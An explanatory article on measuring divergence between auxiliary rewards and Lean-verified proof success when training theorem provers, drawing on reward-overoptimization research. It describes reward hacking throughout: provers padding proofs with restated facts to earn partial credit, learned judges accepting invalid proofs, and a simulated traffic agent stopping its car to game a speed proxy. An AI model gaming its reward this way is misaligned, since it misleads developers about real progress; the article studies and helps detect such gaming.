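# Tracking divergence between auxiliary reward and kernel-verified success during prover training

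## What does a theorem prover get rewarded for during training?

A neural theorem prover, or prover for short, is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language strict enough for a computer program to check every step. Lean is a common choice. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is a program that reports errors in a proof and accepts or rejects the finished version.

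Developers usually start with a model that has learned to imitate existing proofs, then improve it by reinforcement learning. The model writes attempts at a theorem, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. The obvious reward is 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 for anything else. On hard theorems that reward is nearly always 0, so some developers add smaller rewards for signs of progress. These added rewards can rise during training without Lean accepting more proofs.

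### A very short proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  exact hq
```

The first line is the statement that for any propositions p and q, given a proof of p (named hp) and a proof of q (named hq), "p and q" holds. The next three lines are tactics. The Lean textbook chapter *Tactics*, from which this example is shortened, defines a tactic as an instruction for building a proof.

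The proof starts with one goal, to prove p ∧ q. The tactic `apply And.intro` replaces it with two subgoals, p and q, using the rule that a proof of each half gives a proof of the whole. Then `exact hp` closes the first and `exact hq` closes the second. The proof state is the list of goals still open at a given moment, each with the facts available for proving it. According to *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, a tactic either succeeds, possibly leaving further subgoals, or fails. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

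If the last line of this proof were `exact hp` again, Lean would report an error, because hp proves p and the open goal is q. Two of the three tactics would still be valid and one of the two subgoals would be closed, but the theorem would remain unproved. If someone instead inserted `have h : p := hp` before the original last line, Lean would accept it, although it only records an existing fact under a new name. Lean would accept fifty more lines like it, and the goal would still be q.

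Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the two main stages in which Lean checks a proof. Elaboration translates what the author wrote into a much simpler core language. It runs the tactics to build a fully explicit proof term, which here just pairs hp with hq. It also stores the proof state at each point in a side table and reports tactics that fail. The kernel then checks the finished term against the rules of the core language. Because the kernel is small and checks every term, a bug in a tactic can cause a confusing error message but should not let a false theorem through.

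Elaboration gives information about the parts of a proof, while the kernel checks the proof as a whole. But the information from elaboration is limited. Kim and Yun (2026) point out in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* that an error-free tactic is a sound step even if it does nothing to help close the proof.

### One training step

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for training an 8-billion-parameter prover. In one step, the model writes eight attempts, called rollouts, at each of 128 theorems, or 1,024 in all. A pool of 64 Lean processes checks them, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails or runs out of time. Checking takes about 420 of the step's about 1,050 seconds, and most of the rest is spent writing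 the attempts and updating the model.

Between the checking and the update comes a comparison. The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same theorem:

Â_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of attempts in the group, r_i is the reward of attempt i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Â_i is the advantage of attempt i. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58.

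The update then raises the probability of every token (word fragment) in the attempts with positive advantage and lowers it in the others. To keep the change small, GRPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, and its standard form also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The next step samples attempts from the updated model.

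### Why pass or fail is often not enough

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, trained a prover on this 0-or-1 reward and described it as accurate but sparse. Sparse rewards can leave a group of attempts contributing nothing to the update. If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so is every numerator in the formula. The same happens if every attempt passes, because every reward then equals the mean. In both cases the denominator is also 0, which is why *OR Else* writes the formula with a small positive floor under the standard deviation.

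Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent if its attempts all pass or all fail. If each attempt passes with probability s, a group of G attempts is silent with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G. With G = 8, a theorem that the prover proves one time in twenty gives a silent group 66% of the time, and one that it proves one time in a hundred does so 92% of the time. These rates fall slowly as groups get larger. With 32 attempts per theorem, the number that Xin and colleagues used, they are still 19% and 72%. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of silent groups at 44% for G = 8.

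One response is to select theorems by how often the model proves them. Xin and colleagues kept about 4,500 on which their starting model had moderate success. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, kept those that the model proved in between one eighth and one half of its attempts, which left 3,800 theorems for one base model and only 1,700 for a stronger one. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, selects during training instead, by sampling more groups of attempts than it needs and discarding those in which all attempts succeed or all fail.

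All this saves computation, but it doesn't help with the theorems the prover cannot yet prove, which a developer most wants it to learn from. Ji and colleagues report that a shrinking supply of usable theorems limits their own method when the base model is already strong.

### Rewards for partial progress

The other response is to use an auxiliary reward, which is any training reward other than acceptance of the whole proof. Developers have tried many of these.

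The simplest reward is for correct format, which encourages the model to put its Lean code in the place the checking program reads it from. Ji and colleagues set this reward at about 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the compilation result.

Others use the information from elaboration. A developer can credit valid tactics before the first error, as Kim and Yun do by penalizing those tactics less than the ones that follow. A developer can also credit closed subgoals. Ji and colleagues tried scoring each tactic by the fraction of open goals it removes, with a minimum of zero. In the short proof above, `exact hp` reduces the open goals from two to one and scores 0.5, and `exact hq` reduces them from one to none and scores 1. But `apply And.intro`, on which the whole proof depends, increases them from one to two and scores 0.

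*Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system for verifying programs, is rewarded partly for how well it decomposes a theorem. A good decomposition splits the theorem into simpler lemmas that together imply it.

Some rewards concern style, but the name of an auxiliary reward is a poor guide to what it reinforces. Ji and colleagues tested a term based on the number of tactics, reasoning that fewer tactics often mean a cleaner proof. As printed, their formula adds the raw count with a positive weight, which favours longer proofs. The code may have used the opposite sign.

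The last kind of reward is a judge's score, which a second trained model gives to the attempt. Milikic and colleagues train such models to predict Lean's verdict because running Lean is slow. They keep the verdicts that Lean returns within about 90 seconds, which are about 43% of the total, and use the judge's predictions for most of the rest.

### When every attempt fails

Most of these schemes fit one formula:

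r = V + wA

V is 1 if the checker accepts the whole proof and 0 if it does not. A is the auxiliary score, and w is the weight that the developer gives it. The average of V over many attempts is the verified pass rate. (V can itself be wrong, if for instance the pipeline fails to notice that the model has altered the statement.)

If A ranges from 0 to 1 and w is less than 1, every accepted proof outranks every failed one, but this ordering offers protection only in groups that contain an accepted proof.

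In this example, a prover makes a group of four attempts at a hard theorem. A is the number of valid tactics before the first error, capped at ten and divided by ten, and w is 0.1. Attempt 4 reaches its score by restating known facts, as in the `have` line above.

| Attempt | A | Advantage if all four fail | Advantage if attempt 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: two valid tactics | 0.2 | −1.00 | −0.65 |
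| 2: four valid tactics | 0.4 | −0.33 | +1.73 |
| 3: four valid tactics | 0.4 | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| 4: ten valid tactics, mostly restatements | 1.0 | +1.67 | −0.47 |

If attempt 2 passes, V outweighs A, so the update reinforces the real proof and makes the padded attempt less likely, along with the other failures. If all four fail, V is the same for every attempt and cancels out, so A alone determines which behaviour the update reinforces. In this example that behaviour is padding, and its advantage is almost as large as the real proof's was in the first case.

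What about the weight? Surely a factor of 0.1 should have kept the effect small. It did not, because the division by the standard deviation cancels it:

(wA_i − w·mean(A)) / (w·std(A)) = (A_i − mean(A)) / std(A)

Setting w to 0.001 would give the same advantages, unless the rewards became so close together that the floor on the standard deviation took effect. A developer who picks a small w for safety therefore reduces A's effect in the mixed groups, where V already had the larger effect, but not in the failed groups.

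Other designs avoid this. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants that Bay and Yearick analyse, leaves out the division, so attempt 4's advantage would be only +0.05. Kim and Yun add their tactic scores after the division. When every attempt fails, their scheme gives −0.05 to each valid tactic before the first error and −0.1 to each tactic from the error onwards, so no part of a failed proof is reinforced. Ji and colleagues train only on groups with at least one pass and one failure, as judged by Lean, so A never determines the advantages alone. A filter on the total reward is weaker. *Goedel-Code-Prover* drops groups whose mean reward is exactly 0 or 1, and a rule like that keeps any failed group with partial credit.

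The ten valid tactics in attempt 4 could instead have been the first ten steps of a twelve-step proof, and the same advantage of +1.67 would then have pushed the model towards proving the theorem. The reward r = V + wA doesn't distinguish the two cases, because in both A rises while V stays at 0 for the time being.

In a single run, a prover can also get better at writing valid proofs while its invalid proofs become more likely to pass the judge. In a run by Milikic and colleagues, the judge accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs at step 25 and 28.9% at step 250. Yet the share of single attempts that Lean accepted on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 school-competition problems, rose from 53.8% to 62.2%. With the smallest of their three judges, the rate of false acceptance reached 99.6% by step 250, so a high score from that judge carried almost no information about the proof.

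When A rises during training, the prover may have become better at proving theorems, or only better at raising A.

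## What did earlier research find when proxy reward and true reward came apart?

Researchers first measured this problem closely in chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a language model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Up to a point, people also prefer those answers, but the reward model makes mistakes, and the chatbot can learn to write answers that score highly because of them.

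The proxy reward is the reward that training optimizes, and the gold reward is the more trusted measure of success. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy past the point where the gold reward starts to fall.

### Replacing people with a model

Measuring overoptimization requires the true, or "gold", reward at many points during optimization, and paying people to compare answers at each point is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter chatbot against one proxy at a time, using the gold model only to evaluate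 the chatbot's answers.

They optimized the proxy reward in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimization. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with a second network's estimate of the expected reward instead of with the rewards of other answers.

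Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. One prompt, run with best-of-n and a 12-million-parameter proxy, was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold score varies erratically on a single prompt, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

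### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the optimized model's outputs, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. At 20 nats, a typical output is about e^20, or half a billion, times as likely as it was at the start.

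With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these two formulas fitted their gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the average gold score, shifted so that the starting model scores 0. The coefficient a controls the early gain, and b controls how quickly that gain erodes. Both can differ by method and proxy. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to training time.

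The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

At that point a − b·log d equals b, so the height of the peak is b times d.

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, which are illustrative rather than fitted values, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48 (about 20 nats), with a height of 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79. It returns to zero at d = 12.2 (about 148 nats).

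The curve is so flat near its peak that the gold score is within about 6% of its maximum at both 9 and 36 nats. The peak's position is also very sensitive to b. With b = 0.5, the peak moves from 20 nats to 7.4, and its height drops to 1.36. Noisy measurements of real data will therefore locate the peak poorly, although missing it slightly lowers the gold score only a little.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several forms and keeping those that fitted best. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score itself.

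The horizontal axis for best-of-n also needs a correction. Gao and colleagues computed the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound, and the true value can be much lower when many answers have the same score. If answers are scored pass or fail and 10% pass, the KL divergence can't exceed log 10, or about 2.3 nats, for any n, but the formula gives about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

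### Why noise alone does not make the gold score fall

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss their curves using four versions of it that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. The simplest is regressional Goodhart. Suppose the proxy score X̂ is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. An answer with a very high proxy score is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky with the noise. If X and Z are normally distributed, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x̂ is

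E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The last factor is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real quality. If quality and noise have equal variance, the factor is one half, so an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is expected to be one point above average in quality. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the factor is one quarter, and the same answer is expected to be half a point above average.

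But the factor is always positive. Under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, however noisy the proxy. The noise makes the proxy overstate the gain, and it never turns the gain into a loss. (If the gold reward is pass or fail and the noise is normal, the straight line becomes an S-shaped curve, which also never falls.)

The assumption about the noise matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied independent errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. As the proxy threshold for keeping an answer rises without limit, the expected gold reward of the kept answers returns to its starting average, because nearly all of them clear the threshold through a huge error. Independent noise can therefore make the gold reward rise and then fall. Under this kind of selection, it cannot push the gold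 reward below the starting level, because a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear the threshold. If selection leaves the gold reward lower than it began, the proxy's errors must depend on quality.

Gao and colleagues think that most of the fall in their experiments came from extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy learns a pattern that holds among ordinary answers and optimization then produces answers for which it fails. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and optimization then lengthens answers past the point where it helps. On this reading, b measures the extremal effect, and the regressional effect is the amount by which a falls short of the slope of the proxy score. This reading is plausible, but they ran no experiment that separates the two effects.

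The amount of error in a proxy reward is a poor predictor of how much harm it does. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers, since optimization moves the model towards whatever scores highest.

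A rise followed by a fall is only one possibility. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four shapes for the gold reward under best-of-n and similar methods: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise. Their theorem excludes any other shape, which seems too strong, because the curve can have several peaks if quality alternates between high and low as the proxy score increases.

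### What changed the curves

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model, the amount of data used to train it, the size of the chatbot and the strength of the KL penalty.

Larger proxies were better. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fitted every proxy size, while b declined smoothly as the proxy grew. By the formula for the peak, a lower b means the gold score peaks later and higher. In the illustration above, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the best achievable gold score by about a third.

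More training data for the proxy also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found that the size of the chatbot made less difference than they had expected, though they compared only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

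The KL penalty for drifting from the starting model did not help either. At any given KL divergence, runs with the penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without it, but no higher gold scores. The penalty stopped the model earlier on the same gold curve, so its effect was similar to ending the run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

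They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so one cannot use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

Finally, they calculated what might happen if a developer retrained the proxy on fresh labels along the way. If the total distance d is divided into k equal stages, and a and b stay the same after each retraining, the final gold score is

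R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

In the illustration, four stages would raise the gold score at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to 4.28. These figures are calculated from the fitted formula, not measured in an experiment, and Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to break down when the stages become short.

### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons that a developer has for training the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, then in their model the gain in gold reward is at most

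σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. The first is that a model that moves only K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), which fits the nearly straight early part of the best-of-n curve when plotted against d. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about the rest. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log m), which grows extremely slowly with m.

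Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The √(log M) and log M curves were clearly distinguishable only for the larger proxies.

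The bound suggests that adding data is a weak remedy. With p = 1, multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only 37%. The bound also suggests that a developer should let K grow in step with log M, which in the same example allows only about six more nats. But it applies to the best achievable gain, so it does not replace Gao and colleagues' account of how the gold score falls once optimization has gone too far. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-n and a related way of reweighting sampled answers, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

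### How far provers resemble chatbots

A prover trained with an auxiliary reward resembles Gao and colleagues' chatbot in that training raises a score that tends to accompany success but can also rise without it. The rest of the set-up is quite different.

| | Chatbot experiments of Gao and colleagues | Typical prover training |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | Score from a 6-billion-parameter model | Lean's verdict on the whole proof |
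| Values of the gold reward | Continuous | 0 or 1, and mostly 0 on hard theorems |
| Use of the gold reward | Measurement only | Measurement, and usually part of the reward |
| Proxy | Learned model | Auxiliary reward, often a fixed program |
| Optimization | Best-of-n or PPO | Usually GRPO or a variant |

Gao and colleagues had to invent a gold reward because the real one was too expensive, and they note that their method misses any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Prover developers can get a much better gold reward with little extra computation. Kim and Yun, for example, check every training attempt with Lean, with a 15-second limit, so they can plot the pass rate and the tactic reward from the same attempts.

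In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that when an imperfect checker accepts some wrong answers during training, no monitor can detect these errors from the checker's verdicts and the training record alone, however complete the record. Detecting them requires separate information about correctness. In prover training, Lean's verdict supplies that information, provided the developer logs it separately from the total reward. A pipeline that relies on a learned judge for most of its verdicts, like that of Milikic and colleagues, has this information for only some of the attempts.

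The most important difference is that the prover earns reward for the gold signal itself, whereas the gold score had no effect on the reward of Gao and colleagues' chatbot. If a prover starts to pad its proofs and finishes fewer of them as a result, it loses reward on every theorem where some attempts still pass. The pressure against padding disappears when all attempts at a theorem fail, but there the pass rate is already zero and cannot fall. The damage would have to appear as a pass rate that never rises, or as a decline on other theorems, since the same model attempts them all. So a flat gold curve under a rising auxiliary reward seems at least as likely in a prover as the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

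True reward can fall as optimization against a proxy increases, even when the true reward is pass-or-fail. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a learned verifier with 6 billion parameters to pick the best of many solutions to school math problems. The share of problems with a correct final answer rose up to 400 solutions per problem, then declined. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

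The two fitted formulas, however, cannot hold for a prover over the whole range of d, because both decrease without limit as d grows, while a pass rate cannot go below zero. A prover that starts by proving 1% of its theorems can lose only one percentage point. Nobody has shown that the formulas hold over part of the range either. The variance formula for regressional Goodhart also does not apply as written, because it assumes a normally distributed gold reward. Its qualitative lesson probably still applies, which is that the auxiliary reward will rise by more than the improvement in proving would justify, even if the prover does not exploit it.

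Some auxiliary rewards are fixed programs, such as the goal-closing score that Ji and colleagues tried. These programs have no parameters to scale and do not learn from comparisons, so the findings on proxy size and data, and the 2026 law, do not apply to them. Heavy-tailed error is not a concern if the score has a maximum, but it could be if the score is a raw count of tactics.

Programmed rewards can still go wrong through extremal Goodhart. Valid tactics accompany success in the starting model's proofs, but stop doing so once the model has learned to restate known facts. The best evidence that optimizing a fixed proxy can lower the true reward comes from outside mathematics. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. The true reward dropped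 in five cases. In one of them, the goal was to shorten the average commute where a ramp joins a highway, and the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled into the traffic, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down.

In four of those five cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the optimized model hardly matters, but they varied model size only by a factor of five, while Pan and colleagues varied it by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. Pan and colleagues' proxies are also more like a prover's programmed reward, although their agents were small networks in simulators. I think a larger prover could be more prone to gaming its reward than a smaller one.

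 The number of published comparisons in proving is too small to settle it.

Training with a learned judge is much closer to Gao and colleagues' set-up, because the judge is itself a reward model. Milikic and colleagues' smallest judge collapsed, which agrees with the finding that smaller proxies fail sooner. Retraining the judge on fresh labels should also be easier for a prover than for a chatbot, since Lean provides the labels. It is unknown how much judge size or retraining matters in provers.

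The general pattern has appeared in several other settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when a model scores answers against written criteria, and Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found that some flawed reward programs lead to gaming while others do no harm. The specific numbers have not been shown to hold across settings, so the KL divergence at which one chatbot peaked is no basis for deciding when to stop training a prover. The result on KL penalties comes from PPO with a learned proxy, so it doesn't establish what the penalty does in GRPO.

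Wahi notes that the difference between a proxy and a gold reward changes with the units of the proxy. Gao and colleagues could subtract one score from the other because they had first put both on a comparable scale. In prover training, the pass rate is a share of attempts, while an auxiliary reward might be a fraction of closed goals or a count of valid tactics. Doubling the auxiliary reward's weight would double its apparent rise even if the proofs stayed the same.

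## How is the divergence measured from a training log?

A developer should record the auxiliary reward before multiplying it by its weight, so that scores stay comparable when the weight changes. The log should contain V, the unweighted A, the theorem's name and the length for every attempt, and the KL divergence from the starting model for every training step. The text of the attempts is also worth keeping, because some checks require the individual proof steps.

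### What standard software leaves out

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation of GRPO, lists the metrics that the software records, including the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, the mean of the weighted sum, and the average length of the attempts. A developer who supplies V and A as two separate functions therefore gets both curves automatically, while one who writes a single function returning V + wA gets only the sum. In either case, these metrics are batch averages, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the auxiliary reward went to accepted or rejected proofs.

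Two of the standard metrics can mislead. The software records KL divergence only when the KL penalty is on, and it is off by default, so a developer who wants the figure has to turn the penalty on or compute the divergence separately. The software also records how often a group's rewards have zero spread, which the documentation explains as all answers being correct or all incorrect. That explanation fits a pass-or-fail reward, but once A is part of the sum, a group of eight failures with different amounts of partial credit has some spread and is not counted. Counting the groups in which V alone has zero spread avoids this problem.

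The log should also include the groups that a filter later discards. If the trainer drops every group whose attempts all fail or all pass, as DAPO does, the pass rate among the remaining groups is a poor measure of how many theorems the prover can prove.

The theorem's name is needed because batches differ in difficulty, and an easy batch raises both A and V. Proof length is a simple check for padding. Kim and Yun found that average length stayed stable under all their reward schemes, which they took as a sign that the gains did not come from trivially longer proofs. KL divergence is useful as a horizontal axis for comparing runs that use the same method, but it is not evidence of gaming. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can drift in ways that affect neither reward, and that a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

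### Why the total reward is not enough

Suppose that during training the pass rate p rises from 0.20 to 0.22 while the mean of A rises from 0.500 to 0.705. (These numbers are invented, and the next few calculations reuse them.) With w = 0.1, the mean total reward rises from 0.250 to about 0.290. The total would have been almost the same if the pass rate had gained twice as much, reaching 0.24, and A had not changed.

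Larger weights make this worse. With w = 0.5, the total would have risen slightly even if the pass rate had halved from 0.20 to 0.10, because the gain from partial credit would have exceeded the loss from the lower pass rate.

The advantages also don't reliably show which rewards an attempt earned. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them, points out that GRPO gives a group with total rewards of 0 and 2 the same advantages as a group with 0 and 1. So if each attempt can earn one point for validity and one for acceptance, an attempt that earned both can have the same advantage as an attempt that earned only one.

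### Two common scales

The gap between the mean of A and p depends on A's units. In the illustration, it rises from 0.300 to 0.485, or from 4.80 to 6.83 if the developer scores A out of ten. Wahi suggests also reporting the gap minus its starting value. This removes a constant offset between the two rewards, but the result still depends on A's units, so Wahi recommends always showing both curves as well.

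Subtracting one score from another works better when two judges grade the same thing. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge and a stronger judge marked the same answers against the same criteria, and the gap between their scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points on one medical benchmark. The paper still does not interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may be more lenient. It relies on the two curves moving apart, since a fixed bias cannot make one fall while the other rises. For A and V, a developer has to construct a common scale.

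One option is the change from the start in standard deviations:

change in A = (mean(A) now − mean(A) at the start) / std(A) at the start

change in V = (p now − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the pass rate at the start, and the square root is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail variable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) standardizes proxy and true rewards similarly, using each reward's mean and standard deviation under a base policy, which for a prover would be the starting model. If A has a standard deviation of 0.25 at the start, then in the illustration A has risen by 0.82 of its standard deviations and V by 0.05 of its own.

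This scale is easy to compute but works poorly on hard theorems. A gain of two percentage points counts as 0.05 when p₀ is 0.20 and as 0.20 when p₀ is 0.01, and the scale is undefined when p₀ is zero. Some lag of V behind A is also normal. If A and V have a correlation of 0.5 among the starting model's attempts, an attempt one standard deviation higher on A is on average only half a standard deviation higher on V.

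The other option is the shortfall, the pass rate that early training predicts for the current A minus the actual pass rate. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between their proxy and gold scores as the same kind of difference, between predicted and actual reward. A prover developer can fit the prediction from the log. Suppose that in the first fifty steps A rose from 0.500 to 0.520 and p rose from 0.200 to 0.215, a gain of 0.75 points of pass rate per point of A. At A = 0.705, the same line predicts a pass rate of 0.354. The actual rate is 0.22, so the shortfall is about 13 percentage points.

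I find the shortfall more useful, because it is in the unit the developer cares about and allows for the ordinary lag. But it depends heavily on the early window. A slope fitted to such a small change is uncertain, and a straight line can't hold throughout if A has a maximum. If the prover was already gaming the reward in the first fifty steps, the prediction will be too low and will hide the problem. The developer also has to settle on the line before looking at later data, because refitting it at every checkpoint would build the divergence into the prediction.

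Either scale produces a noisy curve, so someone has to decide when a fluctuation counts as a divergence. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge to give a bonus to answers with a certain feature, such as self-praise. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed curves had both crossed their thresholds: the gap between biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They repeated this with twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step. In a prover, the share of high-scoring attempts that contain restated facts could serve as the second signal.

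### Splitting the rise into successes and failures

Neither scale tells the developer where the extra credit came from. That takes only a little arithmetic, because every attempt is either accepted or rejected:

mean(A) = p · A_success + (1 − p) · A_failure

A_success is the mean of A among accepted proofs and A_failure is the mean among rejected ones. In the illustration:

| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
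| Pass rate p | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| A_success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A_failure | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| mean(A) | 0.500 | 0.705 |

Writing Δ for a change between the two dates and a bar for the average of the two values, the change in mean(A) has exactly three parts:

Δmean(A) = (Ā_success − Ā_failure) · Δp + p̄ · ΔA_success + (1 − p̄) · ΔA_failure

More successes contributed (0.90 − 0.525) × 0.02 = 0.0075 to the rise. Credit among successes did not change, so it contributed 0.21 × 0 = 0. Higher credit among failures contributed 0.79 × 0.25 = 0.1975. The total rise is 0.205, and less than 4% of it came from proving more theorems.

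The midpoint averages are a convention. With the starting values as weights, the parts would be 0.010, 0 and 0.200, with −0.005 left over because p and A_failure both changed. Averaging the start and end values splits that leftover equally.

A rise in A_success means that accepted proofs are receiving more credit than before. The cause might be padding, which Lean accepts. Under some schemes, A_success cannot rise. Kim and Yun give every tactic in an accepted proof a score of 1 and apply small penalties only to rejected proofs. Averaging these scores within each attempt makes A_success always 1 and keeps A_failure between −0.1 and −0.05. The mean tactic reward is then little more than the pass rate on a different scale, so seeing the two rise together is not reassuring. A developer using such a scheme should also log a quantity that can vary, such as the share of tactics before the first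 error.

A rise in A_failure is harder to interpret, because failed attempts often contain progress. *ProofGap* (2026) tests models on complete theorems and on small proof obligations taken from textbook solutions to the same exercises. Where the models failed to prove the theorem, they still proved at least one of its obligations in 72–78% of exercises, and at least three quarters of its obligations in about 5%. On average, they proved 26–29% of the obligations when they failed on the theorem and 75–79% when they succeeded. So A_failure should rise for a while as a prover gets closer to its first proofs.

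Improvement can also lower A_failure, because the failures most likely to become successes are those that were nearly complete. If 2% of all attempts, with an average A of 0.90, go from failure to success, A_failure drops from 0.40 to 0.387 even though no attempt got worse. The developer should also compute the split on the same theorems at both dates, because a change in the mix of theorems can otherwise look like a change in any of the three parts.

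### Correlation within a theorem

The split compares two dates. A correlation can be computed at one date, and it shows more directly whether attempts with more partial credit are more likely to be accepted than other attempts at the same theorem.

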